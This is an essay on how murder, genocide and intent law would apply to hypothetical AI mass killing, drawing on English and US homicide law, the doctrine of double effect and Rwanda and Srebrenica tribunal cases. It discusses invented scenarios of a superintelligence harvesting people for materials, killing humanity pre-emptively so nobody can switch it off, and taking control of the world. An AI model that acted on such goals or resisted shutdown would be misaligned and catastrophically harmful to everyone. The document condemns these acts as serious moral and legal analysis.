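# When AI Kills on a Mass Scale: Murder, Genocide and Moral Responsibility

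## What murder, genocide and extermination mean, and where intent can lie when an AI kills

A murderer can use artificial intelligence as a tool, and an army can use it to pick targets. A badly built system can cause deaths that nobody wanted, and some researchers fear that a future system could kill people in pursuit of its own goals. The number of deaths could range from a few to all of humanity. Lawyers and philosophers who ask how to judge such deaths mostly use concepts that predate AI, above all murder, genocide and intent. These concepts depend more on the killer's state of mind than on how many people die, so causing the same number of deaths can be murder, a lesser crime or no crime at all.

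Murder is wrongful killing with intent to kill, or with a degree of indifference to life that law or morality treats as equivalent. A woman who poisons her business partner to get his shares murders him. Manslaughter covers unlawful killings that are generally less blameworthy: two men quarrel outside a pub, one shoves the other, and the man who falls hits his head on the kerb and dies. The border between the two offences runs in different places in different countries. In England and Wales, as the Law Commission explains in *Homicide law* (2025), murder also takes in a killer who meant only to cause grievous bodily harm, that is, really serious injury. (The Commission is the statutory body that recommends law reforms to the government there.)

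The 1948 Genocide Convention defines the crime of genocide as killing members of a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, or committing certain other listed acts against them, with intent to destroy the group, in whole or in part, as such. In Rwanda in 1994, the organisers of the killing set out to destroy the Tutsi, and their followers killed people for being Tutsi. Lawyers call the aim of destroying the group itself "special intent", and international tribunals have had to work out what proves it. Extermination, a crime against humanity, does not require this aim. A commander who starves a besieged city to death as part of a wider attack on civilians commits extermination even if he does not know or care what groups its people belong to.

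*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines omnicide as the killing of all, or almost all, human beings. An engineered plague that left a few thousand survivors would count, but extinction through falling birth rates would not, because nobody is killed. Unlike the other terms, "omnicide" describes only an outcome, so it applies whether the deaths are murders or nobody has committed a crime.

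### Grades of fault

Suppose a man ships a crate of junk by air, insures it for a large sum and hides a bomb inside. He knows that everyone on board will die when the bomb goes off, but he has nothing against them. If they all parachuted to safety, he would be relieved, and he would still collect the insurance money. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) quotes a version of this example from the Law Commission. It has become a standard way to show that the question "Did he intend to kill them?" has more than one answer.

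The man directly intends to destroy the crate. Direct intent covers a person's ends and the means he chooses to reach them, however little he cares about the means themselves. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his further purpose. The bomber has oblique intent to kill the passengers, because he acts knowing that they will die, although their deaths are neither his end nor a means of getting paid.

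If the policy is instead on the life of the man's wife, who is on the flight, he directly intends her death because the payout depends on it, even if he is sorry about it. The other passengers' deaths remain a side effect, which he intends only obliquely. A person can also directly intend a result that is unlikely. Ashton borrows the case of an assassin who fires from so far away that he will almost certainly miss. If he hits, he killed his victim intentionally, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity.

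In another version, the man sets the timer for an hour after landing, when the hold should be empty. He knows that flights run late and that a delay would put the explosion in mid-air, but he goes ahead anyway. The flight is late, and everyone dies. He was reckless, because he consciously took a substantial and unjustified risk. The airport screener who waved the crate through without looking at the X-ray was negligent. She did not consciously take a risk, but she failed to notice a danger that she should have noticed.

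### How certain is certain enough?

A person who acts knowing that people may die can think their deaths anything from barely possible to almost certain, and English judges spent decades deciding where in that range murder begins. In 1960 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a defendant was taken to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed that in 1967, and since then courts have had to consider what was actually in the defendant's mind. In 1974 the Lords upheld, by three votes to two, the murder conviction of a woman who had burned down the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The trial judge had told the jury it was enough that she knew death or serious harm was highly probable. The three judges in the majority disagreed about how probable it had to be.

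The present test comes from the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords quashed the conviction and substituted manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, held that the phrase "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. Where the defendant did not aim at death or serious harm, a jury may find intention only if it was a "virtual certainty", barring some unforeseen intervention, that his act would kill or seriously injure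 someone, and he realised this.

The cargo bomber easily meets that test, but the man with the late timer does not. Lord Steyn accepted that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may escape a murder conviction, since he did not foresee that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn thought this tolerable because manslaughter can also carry a life sentence.

Ashton discusses a second problem with requiring virtual certainty. If the cargo bomb is badly made and has an even chance of failing, the deaths are no longer virtually certain when the man hands over the crate. Yet it would be odd if the bomb's poor construction reduced the crime from murder to manslaughter. A 1993 Law Commission draft avoids this problem by saying that a person intends a side effect if he knows it would occur, in the ordinary course of events, if he achieved his purpose. This definition matters for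 any plan that will probably fail but would kill everyone if it worked.

The American counterpart is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal legislation that the American Law Institute issued in 1962. Antill (2022) describes its four grades of fault as dominant in American criminal law. A person acts purposely if it is his "conscious object" to cause the result, and knowingly if he is aware that the result is "practically certain". He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. The Code's homicide article, reproduced in H2O's *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, defines killing purposely or knowingly as murder.

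| The case | Grade of fault | England and Wales | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insures his wife's life and bombs her flight | Direct intent to kill her | Murder | Murder (purposely) |
| Insures the crate; bomb set for mid-flight | Oblique intent | Murder, if the jury finds intention | Murder (knowingly) |
| Insures the crate; bomb set for after landing, flight late | Recklessness | Manslaughter | Manslaughter, or murder if he showed extreme indifference to life |
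| Screener ignores the X-ray | Negligence | Manslaughter only if the negligence was gross | Negligent homicide, if the lapse was a gross deviation |

The two systems differ most in the third row. Under the Code, a reckless killing is murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life", and courts presume that indifference in people who kill while committing certain felonies, such as arson. English law has no such category, so a person who kills by knowingly risking the lives of everyone on a plane, or everyone on Earth, is guilty of manslaughter at most, unless he also intended death or serious harm.

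The Code and *Woollin* also differ on a smaller point in the second row. Under the Code, knowledge is enough. Under *Woollin*, a jury that is sure of both conditions may find intention but need not. Lord Steyn himself wrote that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended one, yet in 2003 the Court of Appeal held it wrong to tell jurors that they must reach that conclusion. The criminal lawyers Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth, whose criticisms the Law Commission reports, object that nobody has explained when a jury should decline to find intention. One possible case, which Ashton takes from the legal scholar J. C. Smith, is a father who throws his child from the window of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury and that the fire would kill. Most people would not want him treated as someone who intended to hurt his child. An explicit rule to that effect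 would be better than relying on the jury's good sense, but the discretion at least allows the right verdict.

In the Code "intentionally" means "purposely", so the cargo bomber commits murder without intending anyone's death in the Code's sense. This makes no difference for murder, but it may matter for genocide, because special intent requires an aim and not just knowledge. Ashton expects that an AI will usually cause harm as a side effect, because a system that pursues a single objective is more likely to hurt people along the way than to set out to hurt them.

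### Four separate questions

People arguing about AI and extinction often confuse how bad the outcome would be, whether anyone acted wrongly, who is to blame, and what to call the act. If geese bring down one plane and a bomb brings down another, for example, and each crash kills two hundred people, the losses are much the same, but only the bombing was wrong.

A person can also do wrong without being to blame. Suppose the bomber pays a courier to drive the crate to the airport and tells him that it holds machine parts. The courier ought not to deliver it, in the sense that anyone who knew the facts would refuse. (Some philosophers would say that he does nothing wrong, given what he believes.) Either way he is blameless, and the law holds the bomber guilty under the doctrine of innocent agency. The same reasoning applies more simply to a person who uses an algorithm to kill. As Ashton notes,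 he is guilty just as he would be with any other tool.

The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) bases the seriousness of an offence on the harm done, the offender's culpability and wider social factors. It treats "fair labelling" as a separate aim, meaning that the name of an offence should match the kind of wrong the offender did. The Commission provisionally proposes to split English murder into first-degree murder, for those who intended to kill, and second-degree murder, for those who intended serious injury. Recklessness would still lead to manslaughter. These proposals are not law. The Commission set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for responses and will make final recommendations only after analysing them. Under the proposals, offences with different names could involve similar culpability. In one of the Commission's examples, a torturer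 who means to injure his victim badly, but not to kill, may be about as culpable as an intentional killer, but if the victim dies he would be guilty only of second-degree murder. Similarly, someone can deny that the death of all humanity would be genocide without thinking it any less terrible than genocide, or those responsible any less guilty.

### Whose intent?

With a bomb on a plane there is usually one suspect. An AI that kills on a vast scale would have developers, owners and users, perhaps a government behind it, and possibly aims of its own. Critch, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, sort omnicides by asking whether an intent to kill lay behind them and, if so, who held it. No AI has caused an omnicide, so all their cases are invented. Invented cases have a use that real ones seldom have, which is that a writer can change one feature and hold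 the others still, as with the switch from cargo insurance to life insurance. The five categories, with the scenario that Critch and Tsimerman give for each, are:

1. No intent to kill. Humanity dies out as a side effect of an automated economy.
2. Intent held by a state. Governments hand their borders to drone fleets with hard-coded "red lines", and one automatic retaliation sets off another until almost everyone is dead.
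3. Intent held by an institution. A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen, keeps the vaccine for its staff as a bargaining chip, and fails to strike a bargain.
4. Intent held by individuals. Small groups who want humanity gone rehearse the attack with their AI systems in a simulated world and then carry it out.
5. Intent held by the AI. Systems that have taken control of the world and no longer need people harvest them, along with the rest of the biosphere, for materials and fuel.

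Any omnicide fits at least one category, and one that fits several goes into the first of them. Suppose a terrorist cell uses an AI to design a plague, and the AI, for reasons of its own, also aims at human extinction. The case belongs in the fourth category, which covers individuals. If a government had ordered the attack, the case would belong in the second. This rule only keeps the categories from overlapping. Using it to judge responsibility would be wrong, because that would leave out the AI's intent in every case that also had a human killer.

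"Intent to kill" also has a broad meaning here. An omnicide counts as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people and nearly everyone died as a result, so the drone war falls into the second category although no government wanted to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman compare this with transferred intent, the doctrine under which a man who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer. The comparison holds for the company with the pathogen but is weaker for the drone war, because a soldier who kills an enemy in lawful combat intends to kill but commits no murder, so there may be no guilty intent to transfer.

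The first category includes people whom a court might convict of murder, as well as the reckless, the negligent and the wholly innocent. In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional scenario, nobody aims to kill humans, but many people accept the deaths as an "inevitable" side effect of industrial progress. Someone who presses on knowing that deaths are inevitable is in much the same position as the cargo bomber, who also had no goal of killing anyone. Under *Woollin* a jury could find that such a person intended the deaths, and under the Model Penal Code that person killed knowingly. Placing a case in this category therefore doesn't settle how culpable its participants were.

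## A superintelligence that kills everyone for resources: is it murder?

Suppose that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, has only one aim, which is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It neither likes nor dislikes people. Finding primes takes computers, which need energy and materials, and the AI sets out to get as much of both as it can. It could end up killing everyone in at least three ways:

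1. Harvest. It takes living people apart and uses the carbon and other elements in their bodies.
2. Pre-emption. It releases a lethal virus, because people might switch it off or build a rival.
3. Pollution. It covers the planet with factories and power stations, knowing that their waste heat will make the Earth too hot for anyone to survive.

Suppose too that the AI is an agent that really has this aim and acts on it, leaving aside whether an AI can have intentions in the sense that guilt requires. A human who did any of these things would be a murderer. In Pre-emption, he would kill people as a means to his end. In Pollution, he would be in the same position as the cargo bomber, whom a court could convict of murder under either the Model Penal Code or *Woollin*. In 1884, an English court heard a case close to Harvest, in which two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, had killed and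 eaten a cabin boy. The court held that this was murder even though they were starving and had nothing against the boy, and a shortage of computing power is a much weaker excuse than starvation.

So if the same standards apply to an AI, each of the three cases is murder. It is harder to say whether they are equally wrong, and whether it matters that the AI needs people's bodies in one case, needs people gone in another, and needs nothing from them in the third.

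### Why an AI with nothing against people might kill them

Some AI safety researchers argue that an AI that did not care about people at all would kill them almost by default. Living things contain a lot of usable energy, and such an AI would have no reason to leave it alone. Even if it could mine asteroids, it would have no reason to pass up the materials on Earth. It could also kill everyone indirectly, for example by surrounding the sun with solar collectors, which would make the Earth freeze. It would have a reason to act early, because a civilisation that has built one superintelligence could build a second that might threaten the first. To prevent this, the AI may find it easier to kill everyone than to guard them forever.

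Other researchers think this is far from certain. One guess is that sparing humanity would take between a trillionth and a billionth of the resources a superintelligence could eventually reach, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay it by about a month. If so, a faint preference for keeping people alive would be enough to save them, and a small chance that someone else would later reward the AI for it might be enough too. These researchers think people would be more likely to die because the AI was in a hurry or in danger. An AI at war with another AI might not be able to wait a month, and a fairly weak one might kill a great many people to take control.

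Proponents of the original argument reply that it was only about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. They think that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that keeps actual people alive, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in general.

This dispute is mostly about how likely the deaths are, but the answer also affects how wrong the killing would be. If the AI could have spared eight billion people by waiting a month, it killed them to gain one more month of computing prime numbers. If a rival would otherwise have destroyed the AI, the AI had more at stake, though not nearly enough to justify killing everyone.

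### The doctrine of double effect

Many philosophers have thought that it is worse to cause a death on purpose than to cause one as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, is the best-known version of this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional statements of it, which come to much the same thing. A person may do something that has both a good effect and a bad one if:

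1. the act itself is good, or at least not wrong;
2. he intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not his means to the good one;
4. the good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

Many defenders add that he must try to keep the harm as small as possible, even at some cost or risk to himself.

The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will kill civilians nearby. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. Under the doctrine of double effect, the first pilot may be justified but the second is not. Catholic writers traditionally treat the ban on terror bombing as absolute, while some secular versions of the doctrine only require a stronger justification for it.

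Applied to the AI, the conditions come out as follows.

| Condition | Harvest | Pre-emption | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act itself is not wrong | Only if we describe it as "collecting carbon" | No | Yes, if it is just building factories |
| The deaths are neither intended nor a means | Disputed | No, at first sight | Yes |
| The good effect is important enough | No | No | No |
| The AI keeps the harm as small as it can | No | No | No |

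The polluting AI has the strongest defense under the doctrine, but the doctrine does not excuse it. Calling a death a side effect is not enough to justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor could not defend a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying that he only meant to relieve the pain. Likewise, finding more primes is not a good enough reason to let anyone die.

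The doctrine makes a difference only when the good effect is large enough. Suppose an asteroid is going to wipe out humanity and the AI can deflect it with a rocket. If the exhaust will kill a thousand people near the launch site, and there is no time to move them, most people would accept the launch. If the AI instead has to turn a thousand people into rocket fuel, many would say it must not do so, even though the same number of people would die.

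### Using people and removing them

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) argued that what is especially bad about the second rocket is that the agent presumes the victims are available for its purposes. Among the killings that the doctrine condemns, he distinguished opportunistic agency, in which the killer benefits from the victim's presence, from eliminative agency, in which the victim is in the way and the killer wants to be rid of him. He thought opportunistic agency was harder to justify.

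*Refuting Otsuka's MET* (Smith, 2023) describes two examples that the philosopher Helen Frowe uses to make a similar point. In one, you are starving and kill a bystander to eat him. In the other, somebody is falling towards you through no fault of his own and will crush you unless you kill him. You benefit from the bystander's presence, because you would starve without him, but you gain nothing from the falling man and would be in no danger if he did not exist. Frowe concludes that killing the falling man is less wrong than killing the bystander, though not that it is permissible. Ross reports that another philosopher, Jonathan Quong, also uses the distinction to separate killing an innocent person who threatens you from killing a bystander.

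We can apply this by asking how each AI would have fared if there had been no people on Earth, ignoring the fact that people built it. The harvesting AI would have had less carbon, the pre-emptive AI would have had one less threat to deal with, and the polluting AI would have done just as well. On Quinn's view, then, Harvest is the worst of the three, followed by Pre-emption and then Pollution.

The comparison with the falling man makes the pre-emptive AI's killing seem more justified than it is, though. The falling man will certainly kill you, while most of the people the AI kills could never have threatened it. A few thousand engineers might be able to build a rival, but babies and subsistence farmers could not. The AI also attacks before anyone has attacked it, and defenders of double effect have usually distinguished killing someone who is plotting against you from fighting off an actual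 assault. And if people try to switch the AI off because it is about to kill them, they are acting in self-defence, so the AI can't use their resistance to justify killing them.

### Could the AI say that it wanted only the atoms?

Critch and Tsimerman use the harvesting of people as their example of an omnicide that the AI intends. But the AI might deny that it intended to kill anyone, because it wanted the carbon in their bodies and had no use for their deaths. If people could somehow survive the process, it would get just as much carbon and would not mind.

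The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, constructed the same defence for the terror bomber. The bomber wants the enemy to believe that many civilians are dead, and to go on believing it until they surrender. For that he needs the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" until the war ends. If they came back to life the following day, his plan would still have worked. He knows they will stay dead, but knowing that something will follow is not the same as intending it. By the same reasoning, an arsonist who needs a building to be in ashes only until the insurance company pays does not intend to destroy it permanently.

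Bennett reached this result by asking whether the person would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that nobody would die. The answer is supposed to reveal what he intended, but it depends on which of his other beliefs change too. If nothing else changes, the terror bomber still believes that his raid will damage morale, so both bombers go ahead. If they also revise their beliefs about what would have caused the deaths, both call off their raids, because the tactical bomber infers that his bombs will miss the factory. Bennett therefore revises only their beliefs about what the deaths would cause. The terror bomber then expects no effect on morale and calls off his raid, while the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory and goes ahead.

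The polluting AI would still build its factories if it thought that nobody would die, so on this test it does not intend the deaths. Strangely, the same is true of the harvesting AI, which takes people apart for their carbon. It would go ahead too, because the carbon does not come from the deaths. The pre-emptive AI would call off its attack if it thought that nobody would die, because living people could still interfere with it. Yet even this AI could argue that it needed people only to be helpless, and that a virus that put everyone into a coma would have done just as well. Its argument is a bit weaker than the terror bomber's, because there is no date after which it would let people recover.

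Bennett himself found such results absurd, and concluded that the idea of intending something as a means is too unclear to play a basic part in morality. Others have tried to save the idea. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote an example from Philippa Foot in which a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as the water rises. The explorers blow him up with dynamite and then say they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought this excuse obviously failed, because the death is too close to what they were aiming at. The AI's excuse about the atoms is just as bad. But nobody has given a satisfactory account of how close a death must be to what someone aims at to count as intended.

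Quinn tried to avoid the problem by not asking whether the agent intends the death. In his version, it is enough that the agent deliberately involves people in something for its own purposes and that they are harmed as a result. The harvesting AI certainly meets this condition, but so do many people who have done nothing very bad. In an example from Fischer and colleagues, Jack wants to ask Mary out without Sam listening, so he lies to get Sam to leave the library. A drunk driver then kills Sam on his way to a coffeehouse. Jack is nothing like a terror bomber, even though he involved Sam in his plans and Sam died because of it.

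In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Jeff McMahan (1994) revises the rule to deal with Jack's case. The agent must intend to affect the victim in some way, and must also either intend a harm or believe that what it intends will be enough to cause serious harm, or a high probability of it. Jack did not believe this. The harvesting AI meets both requirements even if it wanted only the atoms, because it knows that taking people apart will kill them. The pre-emptive AI also meets them, even if it wanted only to make people helpless, because it chose a virus that it knew would kill them. The polluting AI does not meet the first requirement, since it does not intend to affect people at all.

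McMahan allows that facts such as people's consent or guilt can cancel the objection to harming them deliberately. He uses this to explain why you may use a flame-thrower on someone who is trying to murder you, even though you know it will kill him. Neither consent nor guilt would cancel the objection to an AI killing everybody.

His version seems the best of these, partly because it considers knowledge as well as intention, while the older versions relied on intention alone. The law of murder also takes knowledge into account. A person who takes a living body apart knows that death is virtually certain, so prosecutors would not need a theory of closeness. Elsewhere, as *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) explains, lawyers and philosophers still have to deal with the "sophisticated" terror bomber, who says that he only wanted people to appear dead. The problem of closeness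 could also matter for genocide, which requires special intent.

### Does it matter what the AI intended?

According to McMahan (2009), most moral philosophers agreed until about 1970 that a person's intention could make the difference between a permissible act and a wrong one. Many have since rejected this view. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon are two of its best-known critics, and their objections don't depend on the claim that only consequences matter.

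Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs. It would be odd to tell him to decide by examining his own intentions rather than what the bombs will hit, how many people they will kill and what good they will do. Scanlon argued that intentions matter mainly for judging how someone made a decision, and so what to think of him. We may blame the terror bomber more, but what he did was wrong because of the facts about the raid. Similarly, suppose that two AIs build identical factories, both knowing that the heat will kill everyone. One wants only to find primes, while the other also hopes to be rid of people. It would be strange to say that only the second AI must stop building.

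Bennett makes a related distinction between the morality people use to decide what to do and the morality they use afterwards to judge each other. He thinks intention is relevant only to the second.

 

McMahan describes a case that counts against Thomson and Scanlon. It is starting to rain, and a man asks his rich uncle to go out and roll up the car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle, and it does. Nobody would object to the request. Now suppose that the nephew is the uncle's heir and sent him out hoping that lightning would strike him. The request and the risk are the same, but many people feel that this time he did something wrong. Thomson and Scanlon can reply that it was permissible for him to ask, and that we are objecting to his character. That reply is plausible, though not obviously right. Whether it is right matters less for the three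 AIs, because killing everyone for the sake of prime numbers would be impermissible whatever the intention. And since the word "murder" is used to blame as well as to describe a wrong act, someone who agrees with Scanlon can still consider intention when deciding whether to use it.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, go further and hold that the three cases are equally wrong if they are equally deadly. Their position looks strongest when the numbers differ. Suppose the asteroid is coming and we must choose between an AI that will turn a thousand people into fuel and one whose exhaust will kill two thousand. If nobody knows who the victims will be, everyone has a better chance of surviving with the first AI. Choosing the second would mean that an extra thousand people die so that nobody is used as fuel, which is hard to justify to them. But consequentialists object to Harvest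 only because its results are bad, so they would have to approve if the AI were making something valuable enough out of people's bodies.

Followers of Kant object to treating people merely as means, and it is hard to think of a plainer example than Harvest. They have more trouble with the other two cases, because neither AI uses anybody. Bennett once suggested that not using the victims could make a killing worse. In a passage quoted in an E-International Relations essay, he says of someone who kills people as a side effect, "He is treating them as nothing." The essay does not go that far, but holds that both kinds of killing are equally wrong, since the victim is dead either way and the killer chose freely. A Kantian can answer that we must also treat people as ends, which means giving weight to their lives and plans, and that all three AIs fail to do so. But this answer condemns all three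 for the same reason, so a Kantian who relies on it gives up the idea that Harvest is worse.

Quinn's explanation of why using people is worse has also met resistance. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects that people can act permissibly for the very reasons Quinn finds offensive. Steinhoff (2018), in *Wild Goose Chase*, argues that neither Quinn nor anyone else has found a good rationale for the doctrine. Being used as raw material may still be especially degrading, but that adds little to the wrong of killing eight billion people.

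The AI's purpose would matter a great deal to any survivors. If a few thousand people were living in a sealed bunker, the pre-emptive AI would search for them, and the polluting AI would leave them alone. Bennett discusses the same contrast between his bombers. A terror bomber who sees you stagger out of the rubble has a reason to drop another bomb, while a tactical bomber may be pleased that you survived. Bennett replies that this is only a difference in your chances of dying, and that the doctrine is supposed to hold even when the chances are equal. He is right that this difference doesn't show that one bomber is more wicked than the other, but the people in the bunker would still have good reason to care about it.

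### Is indifference a defence?

The polluting AI would have no malice towards anyone, but that may not stop it from being a murderer, because most people seem to think that human beings can do harm intentionally without malice. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people in a New York park a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much money as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other participants read the same story, except that the programme helped the environment. In the first group, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the second group said that he had helped it intentionally. In 2018 the Many Labs 2 project, which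 repeated well-known experiments in laboratories around the world, found the same pattern with thousands of participants.

The polluting AI has the chairman's attitude, so most people would probably say that it killed everyone intentionally. But this is weak evidence that it did. The chairman was equally indifferent in both stories, which differed in whether the side effect was bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may call a result intentional because they already disapprove of it, and gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and into a workman. Many people would say that he meant to kill the workman, but would not say so if he had diverted it to save five lives. If our judgments work like this, we can't use the judgment that the AI killed intentionally to show how wrong the killing was. The same tendency may partly explain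 why it sounds so absurd to say that the harvesting AI did not intend anyone to die.

A better reply to the claim about malice is that murder has never required hatred. A contract killer may know nothing about his victim except an address. The old legal phrase "malice aforethought" does not mean ill will, despite how it sounds. The polluting AI, like the cargo bomber, has no ill will but knows that people will die. If it had thought only that the heat might kill everyone and gone ahead anyway, it could still be a murderer under the Model Penal Code's rule on extreme indifference.

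The moral reply is much the same. Bennett, adapting Aquinas, says that the tactical bomber would rather have the civilians die than call off the raid, and therefore needs a very good excuse. The polluting AI would rather have everyone die than find its primes a little more slowly. It is so indifferent to people that it would have given up nothing to save them. If a landlord burned down a block of flats with the tenants inside because it was cheaper than hiring a demolition crew, we would not think much better of him on learning that he had nothing against them.

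Whether an AI is indifferent or hateful makes some difference. An AI that hated people might torture them or refuse any bargain, while an indifferent one would stop if stopping got it more primes. Indifference also counts so heavily against the landlord partly because we assume that he could have cared about his tenants and that he understood why he should. The same may not be true of an AI. If it could not understand why it should care about people, its killings would be just as terrible, but it would be harder to call it a murderer.

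## Would it be genocide? What the tribunals have required

A person who killed everyone on Earth for their resources would be a murderer, but a court might well acquit him of genocide. Even though he would have destroyed every nation and religion, the prosecution would still have to prove that he intended to.

Article II of the 1948 Genocide Convention lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, deliberately inflicting on the group conditions of life "calculated to bring about its physical destruction", imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. A government could therefore commit genocide without killing anyone, for example by sterilising every member of a small people.

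The group has to be national, ethnical, racial or religious. A UN General Assembly resolution of 1946 had included political groups, but the states that negotiated the Convention left them out, so a dictator who kills every communist because of their politics commits other crimes but not genocide. The four categories can be hard to apply even in an obvious case. Hutu and Tutsi shared a language and, for the most part, a religion, and the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda had to decide what kind of group the Tutsi were. In *Prosecutor v. Clément Kayishema and Obed Ruzindana* (1999), the judges accepted that they were an ethnic group, partly because Rwandans had been required since 1931 to carry identity cards that stated their ethnicity.

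The killer must intend to destroy the group "in whole or in part". If he sets out to wipe out a people of a million and the police stop him after ten murders, he has still committed genocide. An arsonist who burns down a boarding house for the insurance money, and happens to kill the last eleven members of a tiny people, has destroyed a group but has not committed genocide, because he lacks the special intent to destroy it.

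The words "as such" mean that the killer must target people because they belong to the group. In 2004 the ICTR's appeal judges held, in the case of the former Rwandan minister Eliézer Niyitegeka, that this phrase separates genocide from mass murder. Membership need not be the killer's only reason. A militiaman who kills his neighbour for being Tutsi is no less guilty if he also wants the man's cattle.

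### Akayesu, Jelisić and Krstić

At least 2,000 Tutsi died in the Rwandan commune of Taba in 1994 while Jean-Paul Akayesu was its mayor, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *The Prosecutor of the Tribunal v. Jean-Paul Akayesu*. The ICTR's *Akayesu Judgment* records the testimony of a Hutu woman, married to a Tutsi man, who asked Akayesu for a document to help keep her children alive. She said he answered that he was not the one who had made them be born Tutsi, and that people killing rats do not spare "rats that are still in the form of fetus". The judges convicted him in September 1998, in what the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Paul Akayesu* describes as the first judgment on genocide by any international court.

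The judges held that special intent requires a perpetrator who "clearly seeks" the result. Few defendants confess to such intent, so the judges allowed courts to infer it from the scale of the killing, other crimes against the same group, and the way the killers picked out its members and left other people alone. They also held that rape can be an act of genocide. The ICTR explains that rape counts, like any other act, if the perpetrator means to destroy a group targeted as such.

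The judgment was less clear about knowledge. In another passage the judges wrote that an offender is culpable because he "knew or should have known" that his act would destroy the group. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and it is hard to see how someone could clearly seek a result that he had failed to notice. Later tribunals have followed the first passage.

Goran Jelisić, a 23-year-old Bosnian Serb who called himself the "Serb Adolf", killed prisoners at a camp in the town of Brčko in May 1992. Witnesses said he had boasted of needing to execute twenty or thirty people before he could drink his morning coffee. He pleaded guilty to thirteen murders but denied genocide. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) argued that it was enough if he knew his acts would inevitably, or even probably, destroy the group. The trial judges disagreed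 and acquitted him of genocide in 1999. They thought he had killed at random, because he enjoyed it and liked the power. He had made one well-known Muslim prisoner play Russian roulette and then given him a pass to leave the camp, which someone determined to destroy the Muslims of Brčko would hardly have done.

In 2001 the appeal judges found that the trial judges had stopped the genocide case too early, since a reasonable court could have convicted on the evidence. They declined to order a new trial, partly because Jelisić was already serving forty years, so the courts never settled whether he had special intent. But the appeal judges did rule that a person can legally commit genocide without belonging to any plan or policy, and that a personal motive such as money or power does not rule out special intent. If a mining company kills every member of a tribe because the tribe refuses to leave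 the land above a lithium deposit, the executives can't defend themselves by saying that they only wanted the lithium, and an AI that kills for resources can't rely on its motive either.

Radislav Krstić commanded the Drina Corps, the part of the Bosnian Serb army responsible for the area around Srebrenica. In July 1995 the army took the town, removed the women, children and elderly, and murdered between 7,000 and 8,000 men. His lawyers argued that these men were too small a part of the Bosnian Muslims for killing them to count as genocide. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic* (2004), the appeal judges replied that the relevant part was the whole Muslim community of Srebrenica, about forty thousand people. That was still a small percentage of Bosnia's Muslims, but the judges also considered the town's strategic importance, its prominence as a UN "safe area", and how far the killers'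 control extended. They wrote that a perpetrator's intent "will always be limited by the opportunity presented to him", a limit that would not apply to an AI that could reach the whole planet.

The lawyers also claimed that the army had killed the men only to remove a military threat. The pre-emptive AI would say something similar about the people it killed with its virus. The judges rejected the claim because the victims included boys, old men and severely disabled people, who posed no serious threat. The army had spared the women and children, but this did not help the defence, because removing them made it impossible for the community to re-form, and killing them would have been harder to hide from the world.

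The judges limited "destroy" to physical or biological destruction. Closing a people's schools and burning its books is not genocide, and neither is driving the people out, unless it is part of an attempt to end their physical existence. The Srebrenica killings met this requirement. The dead made up about a fifth of the community, and the army knew that the community would probably not survive without them. The judges treated that knowledge as evidence of the planners' intent.

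They nevertheless set aside Krstić's own conviction as a perpetrator. He had known that the army's main staff meant to destroy the community and had let them use his troops, but the judges were not convinced that he shared the staff's aim. They convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide instead and reduced his sentence from 46 years to 35. One judge, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, dissented because, IWPR reports, he thought Krstić had done much more than aid and abet. Lawyers still argue about this distinction, because someone who knowingly helps a genocide without sharing its aim is an accomplice, yet may have contributed more to the killing than many of the people who wanted it.

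### Wanting the group gone and knowing it will go

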